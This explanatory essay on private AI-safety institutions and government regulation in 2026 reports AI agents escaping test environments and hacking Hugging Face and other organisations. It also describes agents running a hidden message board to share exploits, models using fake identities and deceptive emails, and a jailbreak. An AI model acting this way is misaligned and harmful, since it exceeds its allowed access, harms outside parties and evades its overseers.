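# Founding private institutions to reduce AI risk when governments are expected to fail

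## What does it mean to found a private institution because governments are expected to fail?

Some people who expect governments to regulate a dangerous technology too little or too late set up a private organisation to reduce the danger. A recent example comes from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, three of the companies that build frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given time). In the summer of 2026 they wanted a standards body for their industry under federal oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that a draft White House order for such a body failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. The three companies then planned a body without federal oversight, which they hope to launch by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

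A private substitute here is a private organisation founded to reduce a risk that its founders expect governments to leave uncontrolled. The idea assumes that controlling the risk would ordinarily be a government's job and that the government in question will not do it, though neither assumption is obviously true.

### Why the job normally falls to the state

A company that sells a risky product considers what an accident would cost the company itself. If the accident would mostly hurt people who neither made nor bought the product, the company leaves out most of the damage, which economists call a negative externality. Suppose a developer expects $100 million in profit from releasing a system that has a one in a thousand chance of doing $200 billion of damage to strangers. The expected damage is $200 million, twice the profit, so the release is bad for society, leaving aside what customers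 gain. Even if a court would make the developer pay, the developer cannot lose more than it owns. If it has $10 billion in assets, its own expected loss is $10 million, so the release is still worthwhile for the developer.

Protection against such an accident is also a public good, because nobody can keep others from benefiting and one person's benefit doesn't reduce anyone else's. Lowering the chance of an engineered epidemic protects people whether or not they paid for it. Everyone therefore has a reason to let others pay, and people buy too little protection. States get around this by taxing and compelling people. Some kinds of safety are private goods, though. A firm whose software gives wrong tax advice loses customers, so the market deals with much of that problem without the state's help.

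Competition makes things worse. Suppose two developers each earn 9 when both spend an extra month on testing. If only one of them tests, the other reaches customers first and earns 12, leaving the careful firm with 4. If neither tests, they split the market evenly, but each can expect to earn only 6 because an accident that discredits the whole industry becomes more likely. Whatever the rival does, a firm earns more by skipping the tests (12 against 9, or 6 against 4), so both skip them and expect 6 each instead of 9. In AI, this pattern is called race dynamics.

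A private agreement could in principle help these two firms, since both prefer 9 to 6 and lack only a way to enforce the bargain. It would do much less about the one-in-a-thousand disaster, because firms that would bear a twentieth of the damage have little shared interest in preventing it, however well they cooperate. A self-interested industry will therefore tend to police the accidents that hurt the industry. To go further, it needs founders who care about outsiders for other reasons, or outside compulsion such as a law.

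### Why states may fail at it

A government fails when it regulates too little, too late or badly, compared with what would reduce the harm at an acceptable cost. The absence of a law does not by itself show failure, because a technology that does little harm may not need one. A strict law can also be a failure if it costs more than the harm it prevents.

The most familiar reason to expect governments to fail is that they are slow. Legislatures take years to pass a statute, while AI developers release new models every few months. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the UK government's testing body, the AI Security Institute, judges that progress in AI has outpaced several of the practices for managing its risks, and that risks now emerge earlier, during development. A check required just before release would come too late for those risks. The institute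 has real expertise, but it says it is not trying to mandate anything.

Most governments have less expertise than that. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, two of whose three authors held senior AI posts in US agencies, says the scarcest resource is people who can test frontier models in a scientifically valid way, and that these people increasingly work in the private sector. Outside testers get access to a model only if its developer allows it, under a non-disclosure agreement and one release at a time.

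Lobbying is another reason to expect governments to fail. The costs of a safety rule fall on a few firms with a strong reason to oppose it, while the benefits are spread so thinly over the public that hardly anyone organises to defend them. Constantin (2026), in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run*, relays a Politico report that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, raised concerns about a proposed national AI regulator in a call to President Trump in mid-August 2026. Constantin sees the call as part of a pattern in which binding reviews become voluntary after contact with industry. 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of The Information's reporting, also links the stalled order to public opposition from Zuckerberg and from Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The sequence suggests that lobbying played a part, but most of the evidence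 comes from anonymous sources, and the order may have lacked support for several reasons.

Rivalry between countries works much like rivalry between firms. A government may fear that slowing its own developers would hand the lead to another country's, and no higher authority can impose a common rule on both countries. *US still pinning down AI approach* (Hess, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the White House was weighing a ban on Chinese open models (models that anyone may download) but had not yet settled how to regulate American ones. The EU and 21 national governments appealed on 22 September for the most capable models to come under international supervision (Stan), but such an appeal binds none of them.

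Some founders fear bad regulation more than a lack of it. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) argues for independent standard-setting and auditing rather than a regulator that the White House would control.

A private founder avoids some of these problems but not others. A company can hire the experts and rewrite a standard in a week. It has no more power over a foreign developer than its own legislature does, and probably less, since the Council on Foreign Relations piece expects allied governments to be reluctant to accept an American, industry-funded body as the arbiter of international standards. Lobbying may also continue in another form, because the firms that would have lobbied a regulator would pay for the body that judges them. The piece compares this with credit-rating agencies, which were paid by the issuers of the securities they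 rated, an arrangement that undermined public trust in the 2008 financial crisis.

### Joining the competition or governing it

Private substitutes come in two kinds, and the arguments for them have little in common.

One kind of institution is the safety-focused lab, an AI developer whose founders say they aim to make advanced AI safer than their rivals would, as OpenAI's founders did in 2015 and Anthropic's in 2021. Such a lab has to build frontier or near-frontier models, and it needs enough revenue or donations to do so. If it works, a more careful organisation holds a position that a less careful one would otherwise hold, but if it goes wrong, it adds another competitor to the race.

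The other kind of institution tries to govern the competitors. Standards bodies, auditors and insurers do not build models. They write rules, check whether developers follow them, or price the risk of an accident. They do not add to the race, but their typical weakness is that nobody has to listen to them. Their influence depends on consent or on a gatekeeper, a firm or body whose refusal shuts others out of a market. An insurer becomes a gatekeeper if customers will not buy from uninsured developers. Otherwise, developers can go without insurance.

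The same people may found both a safety-focused lab and a standards body. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic compete with one another and are also planning the standards body, so doubts about whether a safety-focused lab will stay careful under competition also apply to any body it helps run.

Both kinds differ from lobbying. A lobbyist tries to change what the state does and achieves nothing if the state doesn't act, whereas a private substitute is supposed to reduce the risk anyway. Many organisations do both. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who heads Google's AI lab DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body that would test models for up to thirty days before release. Participation would be voluntary at first and later required for deployment in the United States. The proposal was lobbying because it was addressed to the government, but the voluntary phase, had it begun, would also have worked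 as a private substitute.

Ordinary corporate self-regulation is harder to distinguish from a private substitute for government. Firms often write rules for themselves to avoid lawsuits, reassure customers, or persuade legislators that no law is necessary. A firm with that last motive hopes the state won't act, whereas the founder of a substitute regrets that it won't. The resulting documents can look identical, and leaders of the same company can hold both motives. In 李's account, a person who had worked with an earlier industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, says that companies and policymakers sometimes set up new bodies in response to public worry. The best available evidence of motive is what founders said and did beforehand. The three companies sought federal oversight before they planned to go without it, which is some evidence that they wanted the state to act. But a rule adopted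 for cynical reasons may still prevent an accident.

### Four questions for any such institution

Four questions distinguish private institutions that could reduce a risk from those that mainly describe it. The accord that AI companies reached with President Trump at the White House on 29 September 2026 is a convenient test case for them.

1. Whom does it cover? What counts is the share of the danger, more than the share of firms, because one developer outside the rules can cause the accident and can meanwhile take customers from those inside. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, lists the signatories as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended the lunch, as Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, reports.

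2. Who can punish? Expulsion hurts only if membership is worth having. A gatekeeper can do more. The strongest arrangement adds a public backstop, a public authority that can step in when the private body or its members fail. The usual model is FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a self-regulatory organisation: US brokers fund it, it sets and enforces their rules, and the federal Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it. The White House accord, by Stan's account, asks for four layers of safety controls and contains no penalties and no timeline.

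3. What effect did anyone measure? Counting audits or published policies measures activity. Counting accidents is better, but it hardly works for rare disasters. If the chance of a catastrophe is 1% a year, ten quiet years have a probability of about 90%. If an institution halves the chance, the figure is about 95%. A quiet decade therefore tells an observer almost nothing about whether the institution worked. The useful evidence lies in between, in a release that somebody delayed, a fault that an auditor found and the firm fixed, or a member that lost its licence. Even that is hard to read in AI, where the Council on Foreign Relations authors see no settled science of assessing frontier models.

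4. Did law follow? Private rules can supply a draft for public ones, as in Hassabis's plan or in the AI Security Institute's hope that best practice will later inform formal standards. They can also cause displacement, which means that they reduce the demand for public rules. Zuckerberg, whom Politico's sources call the accord's chief architect, told reporters that "this is a start". Duball's reading is that the United States will stick to a self-regulatory framework.

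### Compared with what?

A fair assessment compares a private institution with what would have happened if nobody had founded it, including whatever the state would have done. Every standards body looks weak next to an ideal regulator with full powers and the best staff, and almost any of them looks like an improvement on a world with no rules.

Whether founding a private body reduces risk depends on how much it lowers the chance of a law, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a law would cut a risk by 50%, and a private body would cut it by 15% for as long as there is no law. If the law has a 10% chance of passing with the private body in place, the expected cut is 10% of 50 plus 90% of 15, or 18.5%. If the chance would also have been 10% without the private body, the expected cut without it would have been only 5%, and founding it was clearly worthwhile. If the chance would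 have been 40%, because legislators would have felt more pressure, the expected cut without it would have been 20%, and founding it made matters slightly worse. The break-even point is a 37% chance of a law without the private body. The body would have the same members and audits in either case, so observing it would not show whether founding it had helped.

Judging a lab's effect requires estimating what would have happened without it, including which laws governments would have passed, where the founders and staff would have worked, and whether rivals would have moved more slowly. Researchers can't observe this directly. They can compare neighbouring countries with and without such an institution, or the same firms before and after it appeared, but both methods are weak when an industry has half a dozen leading firms and most of them operate worldwide.

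The planned AI standards body already raises the difficulty. It lacks the government oversight in the draft order, but it may well be better than nothing. According to 李, the White House told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further. If officials meant that, the private body could lead to a public one. If they were politely refusing, the private body should be compared with having no federal body at all. A founder who expects government to fail is predicting which of these is true.

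## Have governments in fact failed to regulate AI?

Governments failed to regulate AI for most of the period since 2015. No major Western government had a law aimed at frontier models when OpenAI was founded in 2015 or when Anthropic was founded in 2021. The record since 2024 is harder to judge. The European Union now has binding rules backed by fines, California has a disclosure law, and the US federal government has made a company withdraw two models without a statute written for that purpose.

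### What binds developers today

The EU's AI Act entered into force in 2024, but the European Commission could not enforce its rules for general-purpose models (those that handle many kinds of task, such as the models behind chatbots) until 2 August 2026. The rules require developers to be transparent and to reduce risk. The Commission's AI Office can now investigate suspected violations, evaluate a model, restrict its sale in the EU and fine the developer up to 3% of its annual sales, which would be $600 million for a company with $20 billion in sales.

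The AI Office already had a first case. In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents, models that act on their own over many steps, had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Both companies volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Bloomberg then reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or slip to January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission has publicly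 confirmed only that it sent the requests and is assessing the replies.

The Act exempts research, which creates a difficulty for the Commission. Bloomberg's sources think the hacks could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the hacks at all, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. If it doesn't, the strongest AI law in force barely applies to a model until its developer puts it on the market, and these hacks happened before then.

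California's law, Senate Bill 53, is lighter. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but the state cannot block a release. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, explains that because companies hold most of the expertise, they design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, and public bodies check their claims. This is meant to provide evidence for later laws, since regulating too early may entrench the wrong practice, while waiting too long leaves people exposed.

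After a year, the study still treats some basic questions as open, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed the frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incident reports. It also recommends that California ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The statute's definitions make that harder because, as passed, it counts a loss of control over a model as a critical incident only if somebody dies or suffers bodily injury. If a model hacked three companies without hurting anybody, the incident would have to qualify under another heading, such as the model deceiving its developer.

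New York and Illinois have followed California's approach. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual fifteen days, and its requirements begin in January 2027. The Illinois legislature passed its own frontier AI bill in the spring of 2026, shortly before members of Congress released a draft federal bill (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, 2026).

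### The federal government before June 2026

President Biden's 2023 executive order required AI companies to share safety test results with the government, but otherwise relied on voluntary commitments. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models* (2026). Federal policy then shifted to winning a race with China and removing rules that might slow it, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, while the states continued to legislate.

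Congress did very little to regulate AI. The law firm Steptoe's tracker of federal AI legislation (2025) lists one enacted law as of December 2025, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate images published without consent. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

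On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order under which developers could voluntarily give the government access to a "covered frontier model" up to 30 days before release. Agencies including the Treasury and the National Security Agency had 60 days to work out how, according to Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system* (2026). An earlier draft set a 90-day window, but the White House cancelled its signing ceremony hours beforehand, reportedly after phone calls from David Sacks, its former AI adviser, and other technology leaders. According to the legal site Lawfare, the main objection was that the order would slow American developers against China, and a narrower one was that voluntary review could become licensing. The final text disclaimed licensing. Just Security, another legal site, argues that the administration had little choice, since the order cited no statute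 that would allow a permit system and the courts would quickly have stopped one.

### How the Commerce Department withdrew two models

Ten days later the administration achieved much the same result through export controls, which are meant to keep sensitive goods and technology out of foreign hands. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export control directive covering its two most advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, the version of Mythos open to the public. US rules can treat giving a foreigner access inside the country as an export, and by Anthropic's account, the directive told it to suspend access "by any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", including its own foreign employees. A company that sells access online cannot readily sort its users by nationality, and Anthropic switched both models off for every customer.

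An unnamed official quoted by Axios gave the reasons. The administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. It was alarmed by a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model past its safeguards, which officials believed could give people without approval access to Fable's hacking abilities. The warning apparently came from Amazon. The official said that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own security, perhaps within weeks. Anthropic's models returned on 1 July, nineteen days after the directive, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

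There is a case for what the department did. If the jailbreak worked as officials feared, the withdrawal gave defenders time, and a legislature could not have acted over a weekend. *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, accepts that governments probably need the power to block dangerous models, which Anthropic itself had long advocated. But it objects that the department had no formal test or agreed threshold, used a law designed for something else, and acted after customers had the model. The administration was also already on bad terms with Anthropic, so outsiders could not tell whether it acted out of concern for safety or dislike for the company.

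Using power this way gives developers poor incentives, even if the decision was right. Without a published threshold, a developer can't tell which safeguards would keep its model on sale, so it gains less by building them and more by staying on good terms with the White House. The next person to find a jailbreak also knows that reporting it may shut down a product their own firm depends on.

The directive also did not address a separate danger at OpenAI, which withdrawing a rival's product could not have affected. Since early May, agents that OpenAI was using to evaluate an unreleased model had been leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. The notes grew into a message board where the agents shared partial exploits and divided up work. OpenAI's researchers later traced the Hugging Face breach to this activity, according to Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its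 AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*.

In June 2026 the US government acted within days and with more force than any private body has, under hardly any published law, whereas founders of private substitutes usually expect a passive government that is slow, short of experts and open to lobbying. Lack of expertise may partly explain how the government acted. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, told Politico that officials had dismissed the risks, had hired none of the experts such work needs, and so ended up with an "almost vibes-based system" for approvals, according to PYMNTS.

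### Rules that only the companies have read

In another federal intervention, OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the federal government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

On 4 August the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others to settle the framework that the June order had called for. The companies agreed to it, and the administration declined to publish it. Nolan pieced together some of the terms from people who knew of them:

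- It reportedly covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, and defines neither "state-of-the-art" nor the risks.
- A developer may submit a nearly finished model for up to 30 days, and an assortment of officials reviews it.
- During the review the model sits in a high-security environment, and the company's own staff have limited access to it.
- Open models, also called open-weight, appear to fall outside.

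The limit on staff access is better than its reputation because it covers what companies do with a model before releasing it, which most earlier proposals ignored. Leaving out open-weight models is harder to defend, because the releases that worry Washington most are open-weight models from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. Smaller American labs that publish their weights fear that being left out will hurt them, because customers will prefer models with the government's approval.

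Critics from different camps objected. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" in SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026). Adam Thierer of R Street, a think tank that usually opposes regulation, told Nolan that the result looked more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's approach. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the framework voluntary in name only. OpenAI's Chris Lehane had welcomed the prospect of a framework but asked for defined criteria and timelines. The public still could not see these in mid-October, when Conner wrote. Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review* reports that an ethics watchdog has since sued for the records.

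By contrast, the accord of 29 September published its terms but bound nobody. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised them as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and "police yourselves". In December the six signatories agreed to hire an outside auditor and form an internal safety monitoring team by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards for technical controls by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

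### Three bills, none of them law

By December 2026 Congress had three serious proposals to regulate AI before it, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) |
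| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests the models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main lever | Power to block dangerous models, with no binding federal safety standards | Approval before any advanced model is released | Government safety standards, power to block release, liability for harm to third parties |

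An independent verification organisation is a private checker that the government licenses. The SAFE AI Act would also let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities. In effect, CAISI could then ban fully automated AI research.

The bills are a long way from law. Only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor, Maloy. The original FRONTIER Act had several Republican sponsors at its introduction in July, according to Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), but Obernolte has not formally joined the revised version. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the new Congress would have to take these up again in January 2027. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect eighteen months after passage, though emergency powers to halt a model would take effect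 almost at once. If Congress passed it in July 2027, the main provisions would begin in January 2029.

### Too little for a decade, or late and now acting?

One argument that the founders were right is that laws take a long time. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 but could not enforce its rules for general-purpose models until August 2026, more than five years later. OpenAI disclosed its agents' breach in July, weeks before enforcement could begin. The United States has set no date for comparable rules. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition of other groups argued that neither the public nor lawmakers have meaningful insight into what the models can do or whether companies keep their own safety commitments. They wrote that voluntary transparency reveals only what the companies choose to disclose.

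The case that governments failed is weaker for the early years, because the AI models of 2016 could do very little harm. Early rules might also have covered the wrong things. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act had no provisions for general-purpose models, and legislators added them during the negotiations. If the Act had passed quickly in its first form, it would have been on time but largely irrelevant to frontier labs.

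The US federal failure dates from about 2023 rather than 2015. By 2023 the government knew enough to demand safety test results, and in January 2025 it dropped that demand without replacing it. Because this was a deliberate reversal rather than slowness, it isn't clear that more staff or better information would have prevented it.

People who think governments are now acting also have good evidence. The EU has asked its questions and may open cases within weeks. State legislatures kept passing laws despite White House opposition. Hashim and colleagues consider it a remarkable shift that no serious bill would now override stronger state laws. But most of this activity has not yet changed anyone's conduct. The two clearest cases of a government changing what a frontier lab released are the withdrawal of Anthropic's models and the restricted launch of GPT-5.6, and both resulted from the government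 actions that look least lawful.

A government that tests AI may still do it badly. In July the UK's AI Security Institute ran cybersecurity evaluations with internet access on and key safety filters off. During the tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took nineteen unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, including creating fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub and sending deceptive emails. The institute made much the same mistake as the companies it might one day supervise, though it disclosed what happened and is adding monitoring.

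### Can the forecast make itself true?

Skilled people who expect a government to fail may work elsewhere, and the government may then fail because it lacks them. Suppose 200 people can test frontier models well, an agency needs 50 of them, and each will join only if they expect the agency to succeed. If all 200 expect it to fail, nobody joins and it fails, but if they all expect it to succeed, it has four candidates for every post and succeeds. A founder who hires ten of them for a private lab doesn't change either outcome, since 190 remain, but one who convinces the whole profession that government is hopeless leaves the agency with no applicants.

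Some evidence fits this story. A Council on Foreign Relations piece describes testing expertise gathering in private companies and recommends scholarships, stable careers and conflict-of-interest rules so that public testing stops being a stepping stone to a lab. The contributor notes in *Trust but Verify*, a small and unrepresentative sample, show that six of its eighteen writers and advisers had changed employer. One went to Anthropic, one to OpenAI, two to the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, one to a research institute and one to the California government office that receives incident reports under SB 53.

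Pay could also explain this pattern, since labs offer far more money than agencies do. People may leave public service for the money even if they believe it works well. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher would have to ask people who turned down government jobs why they did.

Governments have also managed to hire AI staff when they wanted to. The White House (2024) counted more than 200 recruits in its federal AI hiring drive by July of that year, although they did all kinds of AI work and probably few of them tested frontier models. Britain found capable testers for its institute. The US government already had a civilian office evaluating frontier models in June 2026, but Trump's order gave the new review to the security agencies instead, as Lawfare points out. Sacks's phone calls, the repeal of Biden's order and the failure to bring the bills to the House floor were all political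 decisions. More engineers in public service might have strengthened the case for a law, but they probably could not have overruled a president.

A rough calculation shows how much of the failure the founders could have caused. If competent federal regulation by 2026 would have had a 20% chance had they all gone into government, and had a 15% chance because they founded companies instead, then the government fails in 85 of 100 cases. The founders' choice made the difference in five of those 85, or about 6%. These numbers are invented, but the effect would have to be several times larger for the founders' forecast of government failure to be a main cause of that failure.

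But the founders' choice also gave OpenAI and Anthropic a place in the White House's discussions of its rules, which by Nolan's account only a handful of companies have. People who had stayed in a testing office would not have had that access, and smaller labs resent it. While the framework stays secret, it is impossible to judge whether this access has made the rules stricter.

The shortage of people would matter most if Congress did act. Under the SAFE AI Act, the government would need evaluators who could work inside every frontier lab and overrule the lab's staff on technical questions. It would have about eighteen months to find them, and most of the qualified candidates would be working for the companies they would have to inspect.

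## Why would founding another AI lab make AI safer?

The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic argued that advanced AI was coming whatever anyone did, so it was better for a careful organisation to be among those building it. They worried mostly about other companies. They rarely mentioned governments in their early writing, and when they did, it was usually as something to work with.

### What OpenAI's founders feared

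On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk. He had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". In that case, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a nonprofit "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world, and said it would obviously "aggressively support all regulation". He was also considering a public letter about regulation, but wanted to wait until the lab was running, when he suspected more people would back it. The emails are in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

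Musk's main fear was DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014. In February 2016 he wrote that it was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be really bad news if it won. A message to Musk, among the trial exhibits that Tech Emails publishes, reads: "You are concerned that Demis [Hassabis] could create an AGI dictatorship. So do we." (AGI is artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.) In July 2017 Musk forwarded an article about China's AI plans. Greg Brockman, another OpenAI founder, replied that the path had to be a nonprofit, then a for-profit company, then a "Government project (when: ??)". He seems to have expected the state to take over at some point.

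The parties to a lawsuit helped choose which emails became public, so other messages may show other motives. But these emails were private, so they are better evidence of motive than the public announcement of December 2015. Musk told Altman that the whole point of that announcement was to attract top talent.

In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) promised a leading research institution that could put a good outcome for everyone above its own interest. It reported $1 billion in donor commitments and did not mention government. The original text called for AI to be as widely distributed "as is possible safely" (reproduced in Conn, *OpenAI Announced*, 2015; quoted in MIT Technology Review, *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI*, 2015). The version now on OpenAI's site omits "safely".

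OpenAI's 2018 Charter explains why its founders wanted a lab rather than a think tank. It argues that the company had to be at the cutting edge to be effective, because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient".

The argument depends on a forecast that governments would fail, but none of this amounts to one. If a capable regulator were going to stop any dangerous system, it would matter much less who built it first. Altman's "almost definitely not" applied to governments as well as everyone else.

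### Why Anthropic's founders left

Dario Amodei was vice president of research at OpenAI until the end of 2020. In 2021 he, his sister Daniela and five others founded Anthropic (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026). He said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* that he and his colleagues had come to believe that more computation and data would keep making models better, with consequences for national security. They also believed that OpenAI's leaders did not take seriously the need to build such systems properly.

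In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, Amodei said his group left OpenAI in a dispute over how to handle the Microsoft deal and sell products, and over whether safety was more than something a company mentions "because it helps with recruiting". He denied that they left over the deal or product sales themselves. He did not blame government in either conversation.

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) does give governments a role. If making AI safe turned out to be nearly impossible, the company's job would be to gather the evidence and warn the world's institutions so that they could prevent dangerous systems. That plan depends on institutions that work. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in February that government action on AI safety had been slow and that the political climate was against regulation. So Anthropic seems to have come to expect government failure mostly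 after its founding.

### Being ahead at the right moment

Suppose some lab will be the first to build AI that can cause a catastrophe, and that much depends on what it does in the following months. A lab with a lead can use that time for testing without being overtaken. In its Charter, OpenAI also promised to stop competing with another careful lab that was ahead and to assist it, typically once that lab had "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

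A lab has to compete hard for years to get a lead. In July 2017 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, said building safe AGI would take the best AI results every year, an increase from 600 graphics chips to 5,000 as soon as possible, and large amounts of capital.

The clearest case of a safety-focused lab giving up a lead is Anthropic's first Claude model. Anthropic trained it in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research before selling it. Amodei puts the delay at about six months and says the company wasn't sure that the model was safe or that it wanted to start a race. He thinks the delay had real commercial costs. The race started anyway when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The delay is good evidence that Anthropic's leaders meant what they said, but it slowed the industry very little.

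A small lead also doesn't give a lab much time for caution. A lab that is two months ahead and needs a year of safety work can do only two months of it before a rival catches up. Anthropic reasoned similarly when it revised its safety policy in 2026. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company dropped its commitment to pause because, if it slowed down alone, less responsible developers would take the lead.

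By September 2026, senior people at OpenAI and Anthropic were saying publicly that the leading labs were not careful enough. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who believed no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic because he thought neither company was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed that the company had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe, though he believed it was trying its best. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after its agents broke into Hugging Face, so a leading lab can slow down at least briefly.

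Another problem is who decides which lab is careful. DeepMind's founders had also talked about the dangers of AI, and reportedly asked for an ethics board when they sold the company to Google. Musk and Altman distrusted DeepMind and founded OpenAI. Amodei distrusted OpenAI's leaders and founded Anthropic, and in 2024 Sutskever left OpenAI and founded Safe Superintelligence. Each new lab reduces every other careful lab's chance of leading. The Charter's promise to stop competing with another careful lab and assist it was a sensible answer to this, but OpenAI is not known to have acted on it. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) expects periods of collaboration with governments and other AGI projects before going further, but does not repeat the promise. Desmarais (2026) noticed the omission in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*.

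### Research that needs the largest models

Anthropic called the need to do safety research on large models a major reason for its existence. Some dangers may appear only in models near human ability, and some safety methods work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, in which a model learns to follow a written set of principles with less human feedback. The company also expected that convincing evidence of the dangers of large models could come only from large models. Buying access to someone else's model would not be enough, because researchers need a model in-house to retrain it or study its internal workings. OpenAI had reached a similar view, writing in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that its best safety work had come from its most capable models.

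I find the general claim plausible, since nobody could have studied how a model behaves as an agent over many hours before such models existed.

But the same Anthropic essay describes a good deal of safety work on small models. Anthropic's researchers had traced how small language models learn from the text in their prompts, and they planned to study deception by training it into models too weak to be dangerous.

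The argument also supports access to a frontier model more than a new company. Amodei's group already had that access at OpenAI. By his account, they lacked leaders who shared their priorities, so the case for a new lab depends on what a differently run company would choose to study. Amodei's best example is mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what the parts of a trained model do. Anthropic funded a team in this field for about four years while the work had no commercial value, and published the results for others to use.

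Other safety research has commercial value, which makes its net effect harder to judge. Training models on human feedback, for example, made them both better behaved and better products. Anthropic acknowledges that people dispute whether this was safety research, but argues that it counts because later safety methods built on it.

### Do rivals copy good practice?

Amodei calls this mechanism the "race to the top". Fortune (2025) describes it as companies competing to build safer systems, whereas in a race to the bottom they compete to release products quickly. In his conversation with Fridman, Amodei argued that trying to change your boss's vision is unproductive, and that it works better to leave and show that another way is possible. If customers, the public and job-seekers like the result, he argued, "people will copy it", and then it doesn't matter which company wins.

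The main test case is the safety framework, a lab's published policy linking the dangerous capabilities of its models to the safeguards it promises. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It consisted of if-then commitments. For example, if a model could give serious help to someone making a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have stricter filters and security in place. OpenAI followed with a trial version of its framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed on 17 May 2024. Williams and Freund count eleven other companies with similar frameworks and say that many modelled theirs on Anthropic's.

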